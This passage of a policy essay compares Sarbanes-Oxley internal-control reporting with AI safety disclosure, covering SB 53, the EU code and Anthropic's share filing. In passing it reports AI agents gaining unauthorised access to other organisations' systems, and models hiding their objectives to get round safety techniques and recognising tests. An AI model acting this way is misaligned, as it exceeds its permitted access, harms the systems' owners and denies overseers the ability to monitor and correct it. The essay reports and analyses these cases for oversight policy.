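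Controls are mostly routine checks, such as having one employee approve a payment and another record it, or comparing the ledger with the bank statement every month. A *material weakness* is a flaw, or a combination of flaws, in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that they will not prevent or catch a material error in the accounts in time. According to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, a single material weakness bars management from calling the controls effective. A company can have one and still publish correct accounts, because the term describes a risk of error. A control report resembles a statement about how safe a model is, since both describe risk.

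The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors and inspects their work. Before that, auditors had largely regulated themselves.

Section 404 requires companies to disclose a material weakness, but not to fix it. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, describes this as a way to force disclosure and rely on investors and lawsuits to press companies to fix the problem. It cites a study of 733 companies that disclosed a material weakness in the three years to 2006. By the end of the first year 59% had fixed it, but 30% were still disclosing the same weakness after three years.

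### Why corrected accounts are a useful check

An outsider can't tell from a clean control report alone whether the controls are sound or whether nobody found, or admitted, a weakness. A *restatement*, a company's public correction of accounts it has already published, helps to separate the two because it shows that a significant error got past the controls. If the company then blames the error on a weak control, the weakness must have existed while the accounts were wrong, and a researcher can look up what the company said about its controls at the time.

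In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) studied only companies whose errors they could link to a weakness in this way. This let them study reporting separately from the quality of the controls, because every company in the sample had a weakness to report. Most of the companies, and their auditors, had called the controls effective. In a summary of the research, Rice and Weber wrote that 32.4% of the companies had reported a material weakness during the period of the error, and that this share had declined over time.

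Companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed outside capital, were large, used one of the largest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. They were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health, had reported problems before, had recently changed their auditor or managers, or had an auditor that did more work.

Some of these patterns suggest that companies failed to find problems, and others that they found problems but didn't report them. An auditor who spends more hours will probably find more. A company about to sell shares has a reason to keep quiet about what it finds, or not to look very hard. New managers may both find and report more, since they look afresh and can blame their predecessors. Rice and Weber ran separate analyses to distinguish detection from disclosure, but they can't observe what a manager knew.

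*Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* looked at companies' first control reports, comparing 56 companies that admitted weaknesses only in an amended report for 2004 with 344 that had reported them the first time. Larger companies, clients of the four biggest audit firms and companies that paid relatively more for non-audit services were again more likely to report weaknesses late. Rice and Weber are cautious about the result for big auditors in their own sample, because auditors also influence whether a company restates at all.

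### How much a clean report is worth

*The effectiveness of the auditor's opinion on the internal controls* (Radu and Segalin Zanella, 2023) compared 53 companies that had restated their accounts with 53 that had not. GAO reports that 34% of the restating companies had received an adverse opinion on their controls during the period of the error or the year before. Among the companies that had not restated, the share was about 6%, or 28.3 percentage points lower.

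An adverse opinion was therefore about six times as common at companies with unreliable accounts. A clean opinion was only 0.7 times as common:

$$\frac{0.34}{0.057} \approx 6.0, \qquad \frac{1-0.34}{1-0.057} \approx 0.70$$

The yearly rate of material restatements at mid-sized companies averaged 2.7% in 2014–2016. From that baseline, an adverse opinion raises the chance of unreliable accounts to about 14%, while a clean one lowers it only to 1.9%. These figures are rough because each group had only 53 companies, but the asymmetry is large. Investors should take an adverse opinion seriously, but a clean one should reassure them very little.

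The record on fraud is similar. GAO cites a study of 127 fraud cases in which auditors had reported material weaknesses beforehand in 36, or 28%. A reported weakness helped predict that fraud would come to light within three years, but investors who relied on a clean report would have had no warning in the other 91 cases.

### Companies that gave a warning fared worse

*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) examined whether the authorities punish companies for failing to disclose weak controls, as one would expect if most companies with weak controls stay silent.

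The study covered 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004, when section 404 took effect, and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 had reported material weaknesses before the restatement and 525 had not. Of the 525, 314 later acknowledged that their controls had been weak. The other 211 did not, so it is unclear whether they had a weakness to report. The share of companies that had given a warning is 20% if those 211 are included and 30% if they are excluded. The second figure is close to the 32.4% in the earlier paper.

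They then compared what happened to the two groups after the restatement. A company that had hidden a huge fraud would get into more trouble than one that had made a small mistake, so they adjusted for the size and duration of the misreporting and the stock market's reaction. The American Accounting Association, which publishes the journal, gives the results in *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*.

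| After the restatement | How much more likely for companies that had reported a weakness beforehand |
|---|---|
| Enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator | about 6% |
| Class-action lawsuit | 5 to 10% |
| New chief executive or chief financial officer within a year | 15 to 26% |
| New external auditor | 6 to 9% |

Finally, they repeated the comparison for cases with some evidence that the misreporting was deliberate, where penalties for failing to warn would be most expected. They again found no sign of such penalties, and the companies that had given a warning still fared worse.

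Rice and colleagues suggest that a company that has disclosed a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that it did not know about it. The disclosure may also help the SEC pick cases it can win. Weber said he was only mildly surprised that companies escaped punishment for failing to report weaknesses, but much more surprised that companies that took the law seriously were penalised.

The explanation is plausible, but the study can't prove it. The earlier paper found that companies in financial trouble, and those with new managers or auditors, were more likely to report a weakness. Troubled companies also tend to attract lawsuits and replace their executives, and the study's adjustments may not fully remove this difference. It is also reasonable to blame an executive more for an error that came through a known gap, but even when this is fair in each case, it can discourage other executives from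 looking for gaps.

Nor does the result show that staying silent pays overall. Let $r_d$ be the chance of a later restatement for a company that discloses its weakness and $r_s$ the chance if it stays silent. Let $P_d$ and $P_s$ be the penalties that follow a restatement in each case, and $m$ the immediate cost of disclosing. Disclosure is then the cheaper course if

$$m + r_d P_d < r_s P_s$$

Rice and colleagues compared $P_d$ with $P_s$ but did not measure $r_d$ or $r_s$. If penalties were 25% higher for a company that had disclosed, and disclosure had no immediate cost, disclosing would still pay as long as it cut the chance of a restatement by more than a fifth. A company might achieve that reduction by promptly fixing the weakness it disclosed.

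But disclosure has an immediate cost. Coates and Srinivasan cite research in which share prices fell by about 0.95% when companies disclosed a material weakness. In another study, the return that investors demanded for holding the shares rose by 0.93 percentage points around a first disclosure. It fell by 1.16 points for companies that looked likely to have weaknesses but received a clean opinion, and by 1.51 points for companies that fixed their weaknesses. Investors therefore rewarded both repairs and clean reports, and a company that thinks nobody will find its weakness can get part of that reward by saying nothing.

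### Reports that follow the error

A control report is supposed to warn investors before an error comes out. In Rice and colleagues' sample, 448 companies acknowledged weak controls at some point, but 314 of them (70%) did so only after announcing their restatements. Those disclosures helped investors understand why something had gone wrong but came too late to warn them.

More recent data show the same pattern. GAO cites a 2024 report by the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, which found that reports of ineffective controls did not predict restatements. But 97% of the control reports that companies issued within a year of announcing a material restatement disclosed at least one material weakness, so companies are evidently good at recognising weak controls once they know about the error.

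The trend in adverse opinions is harder to interpret. Audit Analytics (2020) reports that auditors found ineffective controls at 15.9% of the companies they assessed for fiscal year 2004 and only 3.5% for 2010. Controls may have improved as companies hired accountants and fixed the obvious problems. But in 2007 the PCAOB relaxed its standard for control audits, and Rice and Weber found that restating companies were becoming less likely to have given a warning. This suggests at least part of the decline came from weaknesses that nobody reported.

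In 2010 and 2011, PCAOB inspectors began to check whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls. The share of adverse opinions later rose again, to a peak in 2016. It seems more likely that auditors looked harder once inspectors were checking their work than that controls got worse. By fiscal 2020 the share had fallen to 4.6%, according to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures*.

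Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, which covers fiscal years up to 2025, reports that adverse opinions fell for the second year in a row. Ideagen attributes the falling rate to newer companies leaving the population, not to companies fixing their controls. In 2025, 76% of adverse reports by management came from companies that had reported weaknesses before.

Auditors' own work has also been deficient surprisingly often. *Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control* (Schroeder and Shepardson, 2016) cites a 2013 PCAOB finding that 15% of the control audits it inspected were ineffective. On a broader measure, the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion on the accounts, the controls or both in 46% of inspected audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

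That doesn't mean two audits in five reached the wrong conclusion, because an auditor can be right without enough evidence. Inspectors also choose many of the audits because they look risky. The biggest firms do much better. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the combined rate for the four largest fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The rate was 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, the next two largest. EY, one of the four, credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. We can't tell from the rates alone how much of the fall came from better audits and how much from changes in what inspectors selected or counted.

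### Evidence that auditors' checks helped

Several studies suggest that control reports under section 404 are more than a ritual, although critics could conclude otherwise from the evidence above. Schroeder and Shepardson found that audits of controls were associated with better controls.

From 2007 to 2014, smaller companies that did not need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls saved a total of $388 million in audit fees, according to *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017). But some of these companies wrongly reported that their controls were effective. The paper estimates that leaving those weaknesses unfixed lowered operating performance by $719 million, and that failing to disclose them delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

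These two costs should not simply be added together, because lower operating performance is a real loss, while a delayed fall in the share price mostly moves money from people who buy too early to people who sell in time. But the $719 million operating loss alone is nearly twice the savings. So an auditor seems to matter, because without one, more companies call weak controls effective and then don't fix them.

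Coates and Srinivasan collect other evidence of benefits. One study compared companies just above and just below the $75 million threshold, which are otherwise much alike. Those above it, which had to comply, reported their earnings more conservatively, but their audit fees rose by 86%. Another study found that auditors were the first to detect 6% of corporate frauds before the Act and 24% after it. About half of the 1,233 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies, and those that stopped had been doing lower-quality work.

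Companies' opinions varied with the question. In a 2013 GAO survey, 80% of companies said the auditor's opinion had benefited the quality of their controls, and 53% said it had benefited their financial reporting. In an SEC survey a few years earlier, only 19% thought the benefits of section 404 exceeded its costs. The 80% is weak evidence by itself, because a company that has spent heavily on controls has some reason to say they got better.

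Coates and Srinivasan conclude that accounting quality appears to have improved after the Act, but that research on whether the Act caused this is weak and the Act's net effect on society remains unknown. Almost every large company came under the Act at once, which left no good comparison group. Restatement rates don't resolve the question either. In 2014–2016, material restatements averaged 2.5% a year at small companies exempt from needing an auditor's opinion and 2.7% at mid-sized companies that needed one. The rate was 4% at "emerging growth companies", which are also exempt but are younger and probably more prone to error anyway.

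The finding that auditors improved controls is consistent with the finding that most weaknesses behind restatements went unreported, because management assesses its controls as of the last day of the year. If an auditor finds a weakness in September and the company fixes it by December, the company can report effective controls, and the auditor's most useful work never appears in the report. This is a strong reason not to judge the Act by its reports alone.

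In May 2026, the SEC proposed changes that would by default exempt about 81% of the domestic companies it analysed from needing an auditor's opinion on their controls, according to Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form. Judging by the evidence from exempt companies, more weaknesses would probably go unreported and unfixed, though audit fees would also fall. GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption.

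### What restating companies cannot show

The finding that only 32.4% gave a warning applies to companies that later restated their accounts. It is not the share of all companies with weak controls that report them. Suppose a share $d$ of companies with weak controls disclose the fact, and that these companies restate at a rate $r_d$ and the silent ones at a rate $r_s$. Among the companies that restate, the share that had given a warning is

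$$\frac{d\,r_d}{d\,r_d + (1-d)\,r_s}$$

Among restating companies with weak controls, 32.4% had disclosed the weaknesses, but the share among all companies with weak controls may differ. If disclosure leads companies to fix their controls and halves their rate of restatement, the overall share is about 49%, because companies that avoid errors this way are missing from the sample. If disclosure instead exposes errors that would have stayed hidden and doubles the rate, the overall share is about 19%. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results may not apply to weaknesses that don't lead to restatements.

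Studies of restatements also miss companies whose errors nobody discovers. Coates and Srinivasan cite an estimate that about 15% of public companies commit fraud in any given year. The estimate comes from researchers who looked at companies that had to change auditors when Arthur Andersen collapsed, assuming that a new auditor would expose what the old one had missed. Even if the true rate is half the estimate, most offenders never appear in a study of restatements.

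Hindsight is a subtler problem. Accounting rules treat a restatement that corrects a material error as an indicator of a material weakness, so a company that restates is under pressure to say its controls were weak. Some of the 314 companies that admitted a weakness afterwards may have had controls that a competent reviewer would have passed beforehand. If so, those companies neither ignored nor hid a weakness, and nobody could have given the warning the law required.

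### Testing the comparison with AI

The argument that well-meant pressure can go wrong assumes that nobody, including the developer, can observe a model's safety quality directly. Accounting is only partly comparable, because a chief financial officer can count the qualified accountants on the payroll and see whether one person both approves and records payments. If most of the companies that didn't report their weaknesses knew about them, they were concealing the problem, and their behavior tells us little about what happens when a company is ignorant. If most didn't know, then companies can miss a risk even when ordinary checks could find it. Rice and Weber's results suggest a mixture, but nobody has measured the proportions.

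Better evidence supports the claim that visible measures track quality only loosely. When a company has a clean opinion on its controls, the odds that its accounts are unreliable are about 30% lower. That is a useful difference, but much smaller than the word "effective" implies.

The accounting studies provide little evidence on whether information gets lost on its way to executives and directors, because researchers who work from public filings can't see where in a company a warning stopped. The Act was meant to prevent such breakdowns in reporting. It required the top two officers to certify that they had evaluated the controls, and it required serious weaknesses to be reported to the audit committee.

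Investors rewarded what they could see, since they demanded a lower return from companies that looked weak but had a clean opinion. This was reasonable, because a clean opinion is evidence, even if it is weak.

It is less clear whether effort then moved towards the visible measure. The best evidence concerns *earnings management*, in which managers adjust their profits to meet a target. They can do this on paper, by changing an estimate such as how many customers will fail to pay, or by changing the business itself, such as by postponing research. Auditors can challenge the estimate but not the decision to postpone research. Coates and Srinivasan cite work showing that manipulation on paper fell significantly after 2002, while manipulation through business decisions rose and offset part of the gain. So some effort moved to decisions that auditors don't check, but the Act still seems to have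 made accounts more reliable.

An AI company under similar pressure might reduce the kinds of misbehaviour that public tests measure while other kinds increase. This shift could be harder to detect than the one in company accounts, where researchers could measure both kinds.

### Why AI safety could do worse

Accountants have a detailed rulebook for what counts as revenue, a cost or an error. When an auditor and a company disagree about a figure, they usually disagree about how to apply a rule they both accept. AI testers have no agreed definition of a safe model, and benchmarks meant to measure the same property often rank models differently. A company can therefore report an improvement that nobody can show to be wrong.

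Auditing is also a profession with exams, standards and inspectors. In 2024 the PCAOB inspected 171 audit firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits. A handful of organisations such as METR do comparable work for AI models, and no official body checks how well they do it. After two decades of inspections, the PCAOB found that 39% of audits lacked enough evidence, so there is little reason to expect a younger profession with no inspections to do better.

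The most important difference is that accounting has restatements. An accounting error leaves traces in bank balances and unpaid invoices, so it often comes out within a few years. People can also discover everyday AI harms, as they did within days of the flattering GPT-4o update. But a catastrophe that has not happened leaves no such traces. If a company wrongly reports that a catastrophic risk is low and nothing goes wrong, nobody will ever correct the report, so a researcher trying to repeat Rice and Weber's study for these risks would have no corrected reports to sample.

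All three differences make the accounting evidence more worrying for AI. Auditors had better definitions, more training and much more feedback than AI testers have, and most restating companies still gave no warning. The 32.4% figure doesn't transfer to AI, however, because it depends on how often accounting errors come to light and on penalties specific to US securities law.

The penalty for earlier disclosure could apply to AI companies more directly. In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes took reckless actions, and a month later it found that the model had attacked real systems. A victim's lawyer could quote that card, whereas a company that had never tested for recklessness would have published no such sentence. No study has yet measured whether AI companies are penalised for this kind of candour, and there are too few cases to tell. Anthropic plans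 to list its shares, which will require it to report on its accounting controls, but section 404 does not cover its safety tests.

### What AI developers can do that accountants cannot

An auditor can recheck a sample of last year's invoices but can't rerun the year with one control removed to see which errors get through. After an accounting scandal, investigators have to rely on documents and on what people say they remember. AI developers can do something close to such a rerun, as Anthropic did when it reran the Mythos 5 break-in with different evidence.

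Agent transcripts are also more complete than financial records. A company's ledger shows that someone approved a payment, but not what that person noticed or ignored. A transcript shows each step an agent took and the text it was responding to, and developers can search their transcripts again when they have a new question or a better model to read them with.

AI developers can plant flaws in models to measure how often their checks fail. Nobody could ethically plant a fraud in a real company's published accounts to see whether the auditors noticed. An AI company can therefore learn that a review is weak without waiting for the equivalent of a restatement, at least for the kinds of flaws it knows how to plant.

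These advantages are substantial and weaken the comparison for common failures. They help much less with rare failures or with models that recognise a test, and a company still has to choose to use them.

A company could apply Rice and Weber's method to its own incidents. After each one, someone outside the safety team would check the last system card published before the incident and record whether the fault was in it and how serious it was rated. If Mythos 5 carried out its break-in before release, its system card came out after the incident, so the reviewer would have to use the company's internal assessments from that time. The dates matter because most companies that restated their accounts and had weak controls acknowledged the weaknesses only after the error had come out.

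## How outside pressure comes to reward documents

Regulators, investors and critics can reward an AI company only for what they can see, which is mostly documents. The *external levers* on safety, meaning any outside pressure on how a company handles it, differ in how much they affect anything beyond those documents.

| Lever | What outsiders can observe | What they therefore reward |
|---|---|---|
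| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks and reports, plus incidents the company reports | Having a framework and not visibly breaking it |
| EU code of practice | The same, plus confidential reports to EU officials | A well-argued case that the risks are acceptable |
| Safety ratings | Published policies, questionnaires, some public test scores | Publishing more |
| Procurement | Certificates and contract terms | Certified procedures and terms that suit the buyer |
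| Insurance | Past losses | Fewer losses of kinds that have already happened |
| Securities disclosure | Statements to investors | Mentioning every risk |
| Public campaigns | Announcements, releases and dropped promises | Conduct that matches the company's words |

### SB 53's first year

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, which they can do in a system card. The state does not set thresholds or prescribe tests.

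The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accuses OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times in 2026. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May, OpenAI published a framework promising to give each new model a risk tier, from one to three, in four categories, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. OpenAI told Forlini it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older framework, which the Midas Project says has no category for loss of control.

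If the allegation is right, OpenAI could have complied by printing four numbers in each system card, however weak the reasoning behind them. But staff would have had to assess loss of control somehow to pick a number. The missing tier may mean that nobody made that assessment, or that OpenAI made it and filed it under another name, and an outsider can't tell which.

A cautious lawyer would draw the wrong lesson from this dispute and advise companies to promise less, since a company that never promises tiers cannot break the law by leaving them out. SB 53 makes withdrawing a promise awkward, because the company must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework, but a company that makes vague promises from the start faces no such burden.

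The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. For companies of this size, the embarrassment of a violation probably matters more than the fine.

The law also narrowly defines the incidents that companies must report. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke the deception and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without physically hurting anyone, and that the state said the incident fell below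 the reporting threshold.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI had once opposed SB 53, and it was the first major AI company to ask for changes. The proposal is good either way, but it could reflect self-interest as well as concern, because it would require OpenAI's rivals to disclose the kind of incident it had already disclosed.

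SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Fining a company for an honest mistake would be harsh, but the exception is most useful to companies that have investigated their risks least, because a company can more easily call a risk low in good faith before it runs a test that might show otherwise. Only the reasonableness requirement limits this, and courts have no settled standard for how thoroughly a reasonable AI developer would investigate.

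The state does not routinely check compliance either. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers are the most promising of these, since only insiders can see that a test was skipped. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection.

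Defenders of the law see it as a first step. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says the law's purpose is to produce evidence for later policy, and accepts that California needs better evaluators and fuller reporting of incidents. (One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers OpenAI.) This defence is reasonable, since without the law the Midas Project would have had no legal duty to hold OpenAI to. But verification needs people who can check what developers report, and so far California relies mostly on trusting the developers.

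### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models. They must justify their judgement that the model's risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. They must also evaluate the models rigorously, consider whether the results hold outside the test, and in many cases use independent evaluators.

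These requirements are meant to address substance, and they also carry heavier penalties. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company that earned revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate for a full year, the maximum would be about $2 billion.

But the AI Office still judges mainly from documents. An official can reject a report that skips the question of real-world validity, but has little basis for objecting if the company writes three careful pages on it and still doesn't know whether its tests are valid. A company that refuses to sign loses the signatories' easier route to compliance, but it still has to meet its duties under the Act.

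The EU did better than California, where disclosing the Hugging Face break-in was voluntary. OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report, although the Act may not cover future incidents.

### Ratings, buyers and insurers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which independent experts grade companies. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, C+, and Alibaba the lowest, D−. The experts worked mainly from public information and a questionnaire. A company with good private practices but few publications would therefore score badly, and it could raise its grade by publishing more, without changing its models.

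The index still deserves attention. Some indicators use outside test results, and a company that publishes nothing gives no one grounds for confidence. The low grades also suggest that the experts did not simply reward long documents. But an executive told to raise the company's grade from C+ to B would find it quicker to publish a whistleblowing policy than to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Results on Gray Swan's tracker of cheating rates are harder to improve with paperwork because Gray Swan runs the agents itself.

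Corporate buyers often ask suppliers for certificates. The main one for AI certifies that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI risks. Anthropic obtained it in January 2025. Certifiers check that a company has suitable procedures and follows them, but they don't estimate how often its models fail.

Governments buy AI too, and in the clearest case of a government using its buying power, it pressed for fewer restrictions. Anthropic refused to give the US military permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that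 one court ruled for the company in August and an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute was about contract terms, which a buyer can read. This is one highly political case, but it shows that a buyer may not favour safety.

Insurers have more reason than any of these outsiders to care about real risk, because they pay when something goes wrong. But they price risk from past losses, and there are none from catastrophic AI harm. Anthropic warned investors in its share-offering document that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. If insurers exclude such losses, companies will get lower premiums for preventing the common harms that insurers can afford to cover.

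### Anthropic's 69,800 words on risk

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, and 15,600 for Meta, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

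In parts of the section, Anthropic is frank about how hard safety is to observe from inside the company. It wrote that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, such as by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline" as a result. It conceded its safeguards against misuse "are incomplete", in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

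Legal protection is a simpler explanation for the length than candour. Investors can sue over a registration statement that misstates or omits something important, but they have a weak case if the company warned them. Adding a warning takes little effort and helps protect the company from a lawsuit, whether or not it does anything about the risk. US courts provide one useful check, because they have found it misleading to describe a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. This gave Anthropic a good legal reason to mention the break-ins.

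Mowshowitz read the filing closely and found it mostly repetitive boilerplate that treated existential risk briefly and in the passive voice. One sentence quoted by ABC News begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". A reader learns that somebody at Anthropic is worried, but not who or how much. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, which is far more informative.

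Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for dealing with dangers to shareholders and calls for a second prospectus about dangers to everyone else. The criticism is fair, but the filing has this focus because securities law exists to protect people who buy shares. Under that law, a harm to strangers counts only if it could affect the share price. A second prospectus would also be another long document, and the company would still have to write it without a measurement of the risk.

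Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act therefore applies to Anthropic. Section 404 usually requires a new public company's management to assess its financial controls starting with the second annual report, which for Anthropic would probably mean early 2028. An outside auditor's opinion should be due at the same time, because Anthropic did not claim the exempt status of an "emerging growth company". The auditor will check how Anthropic records revenue and computing contracts, but not whether a biology test is valid or whether anyone reads the transcripts.

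One part of the Act bears on model safety. Rules that followed from section 302 require public companies to have procedures for bringing any information that belongs in their filings, financial or not, to the attention of senior managers. In 2023 the SEC penalised the games company Activision Blizzard partly because it had no adequate system for collecting complaints of workplace misconduct for this purpose. An AI company that failed to report a serious model incident to its executives might face a similar charge. That risk could reduce the loss of information inside the company, but managers can't report problems that nobody has discovered.

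### A small model of effort

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). When a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measured tasks can draw effort away from the rest. The standard example is paying teachers for test scores, which may lead them to spend less time encouraging curiosity and reasoning. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the employer may do best with weak incentives for the measured ones.

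In a version for AI safety, a company chooses artifact effort $a$, which goes into documents and certificates, and substance effort $s$. Outsiders pay it $\beta$ for each unit of $a$. Its own motives are worth $m$ for each unit of $s$. After subtracting the cost of effort, the company gets

$$\beta a + m s - \frac{a^2+s^2}{2} - k\,a\,s$$

The number $k$, between −1 and 1, describes how the two kinds of work affect each other. If the same few experts do both, an hour on one makes the other more expensive and $k$ is positive. If writing the document forces people to go and look at the model, $k$ is negative. The company adds effort of each kind until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

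$$a = \beta - k s, \qquad s = m - k a$$

Solving the two equations together gives

$$s = \frac{m-k\beta}{1-k^2}, \qquad a = \frac{\beta-km}{1-k^2}$$

With $m=1$, stronger outside pressure has opposite effects depending on the sign of $k$:

| Outside reward $\beta$ | $s$ when $k=0.5$ | $a$ when $k=0.5$ | $s$ when $k=-0.5$ | $a$ when $k=-0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |
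| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.67 | 3.33 |

In the case with positive $k$, quadrupling the reward for documents eliminates the real work entirely, because doing both becomes too demanding. The company has not become more cynical, since $m$ is the same in every row.

Internal opacity lowers $m$. A chief executive may care about safety and still be unable to promote the team that improved it, because nobody can tell which team that was. If this halves $m$ to 0.5 while $k$ stays at 0.5, substance $s$ already reaches zero at $\beta=1$. With $k=-0.5$ and $\beta=1$, halving $m$ cuts $s$ only from 2 to 1.33, because outside pressure partly makes up for the weaker internal incentive.

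The model leaves out a lot. Outsiders sometimes do see substance, the cost of effort may not take the form assumed here, and a company could hire more people. The zero in the table is therefore not a forecast. The model is useful because it narrows a general suspicion of paperwork to a question about the sign of $k$.

### Which way paperwork pushes

No study has measured $k$ at an AI company. I know of no published figures on how safety staff divide their time between documents and testing, or on how that division changed when SB 53 took effect. The available evidence is a few episodes.

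Some of them suggest a negative $k$. An outside demand led directly to Anthropic's discovery of the January break-in, which it found while assembling transcripts for METR. SB 53 requires regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its own models, which could prompt a company to examine a risk it might otherwise have put off. If OpenAI had filled in its loss-of-control tiers, someone would have had to think about them.

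The share filing suggests a $k$ near zero. Lawyers and finance staff presumably wrote most of its 69,800 words, so it probably took little of the safety researchers' time. Anthropic also seems to have learned little about its models from writing it, since the most striking safety disclosures repeated incidents it had already announced.

The evidence for a positive $k$ is mostly arithmetic. Few people can both design a dangerous-capability test and explain its limits to a regulator. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, and someone who spent two of those weeks on a system card would have had a fifth less time to test the next model. This effect is plausible, but nobody has documented a company skipping a test because of it.

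The lack of documented cases of crowding out is weak evidence against it. A company may announce a discovery that came from paperwork, but when paperwork keeps someone from running a test, the company has nothing to announce and perhaps nobody notices. The public record will therefore make $k$ look more negative than it is.

My best guess is that paperwork can help or hurt, depending on the document. It probably helps when it sends people back to raw evidence, such as transcripts for an outside team, but not when they can write it from last year's version. The accounting evidence is compatible with this, since audits of controls were associated with better controls, while some manipulation of profits moved to decisions that auditors don't check.

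Researchers could try to measure $k$ more directly. SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, so they could compare developers just above and just below that line, as others did with the Sarbanes-Oxley threshold. But very few companies near the line train models large enough for the law to cover. Time records from one large developer, before and after a new reporting duty, would probably be more informative.

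### Whether outsiders punish candour

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies that had warned of weak controls fared worse after correcting their accounts than companies that had given no warning. AI companies might learn to fear the same treatment if they disclose weaknesses.

Anthropic met suspicion in July when it disclosed its first three break-ins. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* called it "tough not to be cynical" and asked whether the announcement was partly marketing. One of the firm's analysts joked that Anthropic was boasting about breaking into three companies to OpenAI's one. The cynicism had some basis, because Anthropic had highlighted that its newest model decided to stop, and its own reruns later showed that this was unusual. But a company deciding whether to publish its next incident will know it can expect mockery.

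OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in also made the company easier to criticize. Forlini calls the lack of a loss-of-control assessment in the system card striking because recent incidents had drawn attention to that danger. Without the disclosure, the omission would have looked like a technicality.

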